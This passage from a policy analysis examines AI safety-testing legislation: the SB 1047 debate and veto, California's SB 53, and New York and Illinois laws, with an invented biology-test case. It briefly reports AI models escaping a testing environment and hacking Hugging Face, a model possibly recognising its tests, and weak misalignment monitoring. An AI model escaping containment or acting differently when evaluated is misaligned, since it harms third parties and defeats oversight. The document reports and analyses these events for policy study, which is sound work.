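Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter to Wiener of 7 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that no standardised evaluation could confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, yet the bill made companies liable on the basis of guidance that nobody had written. She also thought the bill neglected harms with better evidence, such as discrimination and misinformation.

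Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had just issued detailed draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. He argued that lawmakers would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards, and that the bill's references to industry practice and NIST guidance would let its requirements develop with the field.

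Lofgren had also written that the bill required companies to adhere to this guidance. The spring version did require developers to implement all applicable guidance, but the June amendments required them only to "consider" it. The sponsors pointed this out in *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to a later letter from House Democrats.

Lofgren was right about the state of the tests, and two years later METR still could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. But weak tests are mainly a reason not to rely on a reassuring result. Her objection would have been strongest against the March version, which excused a developer from most duties based on such a result. The August version had no such exemption. A developer still could not know in advance how much testing a court would consider careful enough, and comparison with other companies would not help much if they all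 used the same poor tests.

The August amendments did not satisfy Lofgren. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new public reporting but repeated that the evaluations were underdeveloped. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological and similar weapons. Such controls do not depend on accurate model evaluations, though they would do little against cyberattacks.

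In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) defended the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them probable and serious enough to make safety testing necessary. They also stressed that the bill demanded little, since companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence. This was a good answer to complaints about the burden, but it does not address Lofgren's worry, because a company's assessment is only as good as its tests. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had complained in the spring that companies should not be "grading their own homework".

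Senator Scott Wiener's main argument for the bill was that it would make companies do testing they had already promised. When he announced the bill in February, his office said it would help write into law the best practices of a new NIST consortium on AI measurement and evaluation. His August letter cited the companies' commitments to the White House and in Seoul. In July 2023, seven companies had promised the White House that they would do internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate subcommittee that such testing was vital, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its release.

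The companies' voluntary promises to the White House made it harder for them to argue that testing was impossible. The bill went beyond those promises by adding audits, penalties and a ban on release, none of which a voluntary pledge can impose. But it required less outside testing than the companies had promised, since an auditor could do the whole job without testing the model.

### What Newsom objected to

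Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Chamber's coalition had made a similar point in the spring. The gap is real, since a small model trained on biological data could have fallen outside the bill.

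Newsom also contrasted a threshold based on cost and computation with an evaluation of a system's "actual risks", but the bill used both. The threshold determined which developers had to test their models, and the tests assessed the actual risks. Wiener had explained to the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, while its performance on a particular task is harder to predict. The bill therefore required developers of unusually large models to test for dangerous abilities, which nobody could otherwise rule out. Regulating small models by their actual risks would require testing them too, so Newsom's objection is, if anything, an argument for more testing.

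The governor next complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Setting matters a great deal for a system that screens job applicants, but less for biological weapons, because someone could get dangerous instructions from an ordinary chatbot. The complaint is stronger as an objection to the cost of compliance, since a developer would have had to meet the bill's requirements even if its customers used the model only for help with emails.

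Newsom also wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. He could have meant that lawmakers need better evidence about where AI is heading before they choose a framework, or that they should judge each model on evidence about that model. The word "trajectory" and his praise for the risk analyses then under way suggest the first reading, which is close to Lofgren's view. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she welcomed the decision and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data". The second reading would support mandatory tests, because a regulator would get evidence about a particular model by testing it.

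In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the bill's requirements for assessment before release, test records or audits. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. But he did not endorse a testing law with a different threshold either, so the message doesn't show that he would have signed one.

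Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the governor's criticisms contradicted each other and that the governor's office had not raised them while there was time to change the text. The criticisms do partly conflict, since Newsom thought the bill covered too few models and was too strict with those it did cover. But the researchers' involvement shows only that the drafters took the risks seriously, not how much a court could infer from a test. Wiener also warned that companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and said he would work with the governor's new expert group the following year.

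### The invented result under three versions

Suppose the hypothetical model is large enough for the bill to apply. As before, both teams found no significant help for novices, and neither tested the model with trained biologists.

Under the March version, the developer would have wanted to use this result to make a positive safety determination, which would have exempted it from most of its duties, but it probably could not have done so properly. The definition of a hazardous capability was not limited to help for novices, and the developer also had to consider what experts could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. A less scrupulous developer might have certified the model anyway and released it before the state saw the results. If the determination proved wrong because the model had recognised the tests, and a rival had already reported that problem, the developer would have lost its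 protection for honest mistakes.

Under the June version, the result would not have exempted the developer from any requirement. If the protocol written before training required a trial with trained biologists, the testing would have been unfinished. If it required only a trial with novices, the developer would have followed its protocol, but the protocol would probably not have provided reasonable assurance. From 2028, the developer would also have needed an auditor's certificate, and the outside body's two weeks of testing would not have replaced it.

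Under the final version, the developer could have released the model if it judged that no unreasonable risk remained. It would have had to keep the test records, report the outcome to the attorney general within 30 days and undergo an audit within the year. If someone later used the model in an attack, the test result would have helped the developer argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the outside test would have helped a little more. A prosecutor could have replied that nobody had tested the model with trained biologists, which would have been a much stronger argument if other developers routinely ran such tests.

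If the tests had instead found that the model significantly helped novices, the March version would have ruled out a positive determination. All three versions would still have allowed a release if safeguards reduced the risk below an unreasonable level. The developer would have made that judgement first, although from 2028 the June version would have required an auditor to certify the developer's compliance before release.

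## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most capable AI models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Wiener then expanded an existing bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

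SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they assess their models for catastrophic risk and to publish a summary of the results. It doesn't set a standard for these assessments or a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

### Trust but verify

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Because developers know the most about their models, the state would let them choose their own tests and safeguards. Developers would have to disclose what they did, and outsiders would check their claims. As a cautionary example, the group cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

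But a developer can disclose only what it has found, so the group also considered outside testing essential. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted this part of the report at length in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The group distinguished contractors from third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It argued that third parties are more independent, and that thousands of people with varied backgrounds could find problems that a company's own team would miss. Many of today's outside tests would not count as third-party under this definition, because the evaluator works under an agreement with the developer.

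Commenters on a draft warned that third-party evaluation was immature because it lacked agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and because evaluators struggled to get access to models. Lofgren had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. The group still recommended outside assessment.

The group also treated companies' test results as evidence of where AI was heading, the kind of evidence Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Lawmakers knew about both results only because the companies had chosen to publish them.

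### What a developer must publish

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 would have, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out these duties in nearly their final form in its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it checks whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. It also describes how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

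By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

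A developer with lower revenue publishes much less, even if its model is just as large. Its report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but does not have to mention any risk assessment.

The law does not specify which tests to run. As the committee put it, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply while relying on weak tests, as long as its framework described them accurately and it carried them out. It could also release a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, unless its framework ruled that out. SB 1047 would have banned a release that posed an unreasonable risk, and signatories to the EU Code must find the risk acceptable under criteria they justify to a regulator.

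### What gives the disclosures force

The duty to follow the framework may be the most important part of SB 53. If a developer commits in its framework to a trial with trained biologists before release, skipping the trial breaks the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would only have broken a pledge.

But the developer can rewrite its framework, even to weaken earlier promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can also write a separate framework for SB 53, as Anthropic did, so the state can't necessarily enforce every promise in the developer's voluntary policy.

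SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It therefore deters lying about tests or hiding bad results more than it deters poor testing, because a developer that honestly drew a reasonable conclusion from a weak test would probably not violate it.

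The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for most testing failures, because a published summary rarely contains enough detail to show that the test was bad.

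Incident reports and whistleblowers could provide some of the missing information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation. An employee who knew that a release report misdescribed a test could tell the attorney general.

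### What the bill lost between July and September

In July, the committee and Wiener agreed on amendments that would have let outsiders learn much more about each test. Most of these provisions, and several that were already in the bill, had been removed by September.

| Subject | July 2025, with the agreed amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had and for how long, whether they were independent, and any constraints on their work or on what they could disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement |
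| Reproducibility | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No requirement |
| Decision to release | Publish the reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | Describe in the framework how assessments inform such decisions |
| Crossing a capability threshold | Publish it, and report the first occurrence to the attorney general | No separate report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
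| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |

The duty to explain the decision to release a model originally covered only models that would pose a catastrophic risk, and the July amendments extended it to every new model. With that duty removed, a developer no longer has to list the limitations of its own assessments, so a reader may learn that a test found no danger without learning why the test could have missed it.

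The auditors required from 2030 would have checked whether a developer followed its framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. Like SB 1047's auditors, they would not necessarily have tested a model. In July the committee acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, but thought a legal requirement with a delayed start would help create a market for them.

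The committee explained that by September Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included dropping the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding a good-faith exception and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Outside red-teamers and auditors therefore lost their protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualified. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and it did not argue that they had been a bad idea.

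The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted changes in September. In a joint letter, they argued that publishing details and reporting to the state could expose trade secrets or help attackers, and that developers shouldn't risk a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

The security concern is a reasonable basis for withholding the contents of a biology test, but the bill already allowed developers to redact sensitive material. The concern is a much weaker reason to conceal that an evaluator had only two weeks to test a model.

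The associations also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and the working group's own warning against thresholds based on company size. They had a point, and the September amendments had made the problem worse by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### The first year

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047.

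The narrowing of SB 53 may also have mattered. The July 2025 bill counted a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it damaged property, but the September version required death or bodily injury. The hack might have qualified under the earlier wording, depending on what damage it did.

In August, after a hack involving its AI agent, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

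California has also begun to regulate auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to a patchwork of standards. The laws could ease the shortage of auditors that worried lawmakers in 2025, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

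Two think-tank reports from the autumn of 2026 broadly defend the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, since a biology test that is demanding today may soon be too easy. It is a weaker reason not to make developers disclose how long a test lasted and what it left out.

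*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government hears about serious incidents, and settle how detailed safety frameworks should be. Cuéllar, one of the authors, helped lead the 2025 working group, so the report is partly a judgement by the approach's designers.

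Singer, Bateman and colleagues also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. So far, verification is the weaker half of "trust but verify". California can review incident reports and sue over false statements, but SB 53 gives no state body the power to test models, which the European Commission has. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, and they will be anonymised.

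### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's evidence

Some developers publish far more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

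METR examined that argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

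METR's reason for agreeing may not hold for long. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the developer has to make the case again for each more capable model. Evidence that safeguards worked, or that the developer could reliably detect misalignment, would stay relevant for longer, but METR found that evidence weaker.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the public report carefully could therefore have come away with too favourable a view, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic misled anyone, since a developer can have good reasons to withhold examples. A reader of the short summary that SB 53 requires would have had even less information.

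Outside review can also affect the public record. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, along with an updated version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines discussed in the update. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily; SB 53 would not have required the company to show METR anything or to publish METR's disagreement.

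### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law does not include the ban and is much closer to SB 53.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports could help the state respond to an accident, but they don't make pre-release tests more reliable.

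Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar to California's law, but from 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. In July 2025, California's committee had believed that New York's bill required audits too, and used this as an argument for adding them to SB 53.

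The Illinois audits will start two years earlier than California's would have. If developers use the same framework in every state, as seems likely, people outside Illinois could also benefit. Auditors can catch a developer that never ran a test it promised, but if they check only compliance, they may have little to say about a weak test that was run as promised.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus among governments and companies, but warns that states still disagree over definitions and scope. California, New York and Illinois take similar approaches to testing before release, and none of them sets a test that every model must pass.

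### The invented result under the state laws

In the invented case, the developer and an outside body both found that the model gave novices no significant help towards a biological weapon. If the developer were large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply, it would first have to check this result against its own framework. It could lawfully release the model if the framework promised only a trial with novices, but not if the framework promised a trial with trained biologists that had not been run.

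The release report would have to summarise the result and the outside body's involvement. It would not have to mention that the outside test lasted two weeks, that access was limited, or that the model might have recognised the tests. The July 2025 version would have required the developer to publish how long the outside body had access, how that access was limited, and the limitations of the assessments behind the developer's decision.

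The report would be accurate if it said "Our tests found no significant help for novices." If it said "Independent experts confirmed that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon," it would go well beyond the evidence, and the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading. The developer would then have to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. However, the attorney general might never learn what the tests had left out unless an employee reported it. The outside testers would also know, but SB 53's whistleblower protections would not cover them.

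New York's law would add little before a model's release. In Illinois, an auditor could check from 2028 whether a developer had run the tests it promised in its framework, though perhaps not until months after the model came out.

If the tests had instead found that the model gave novices significant help, SB 53 would have required the developer to apply whatever safeguards its framework prescribed and to publish a summary of the result. The developer could still have released the model if its framework allowed it, and California could not have used SB 53 to block the release as too risky.
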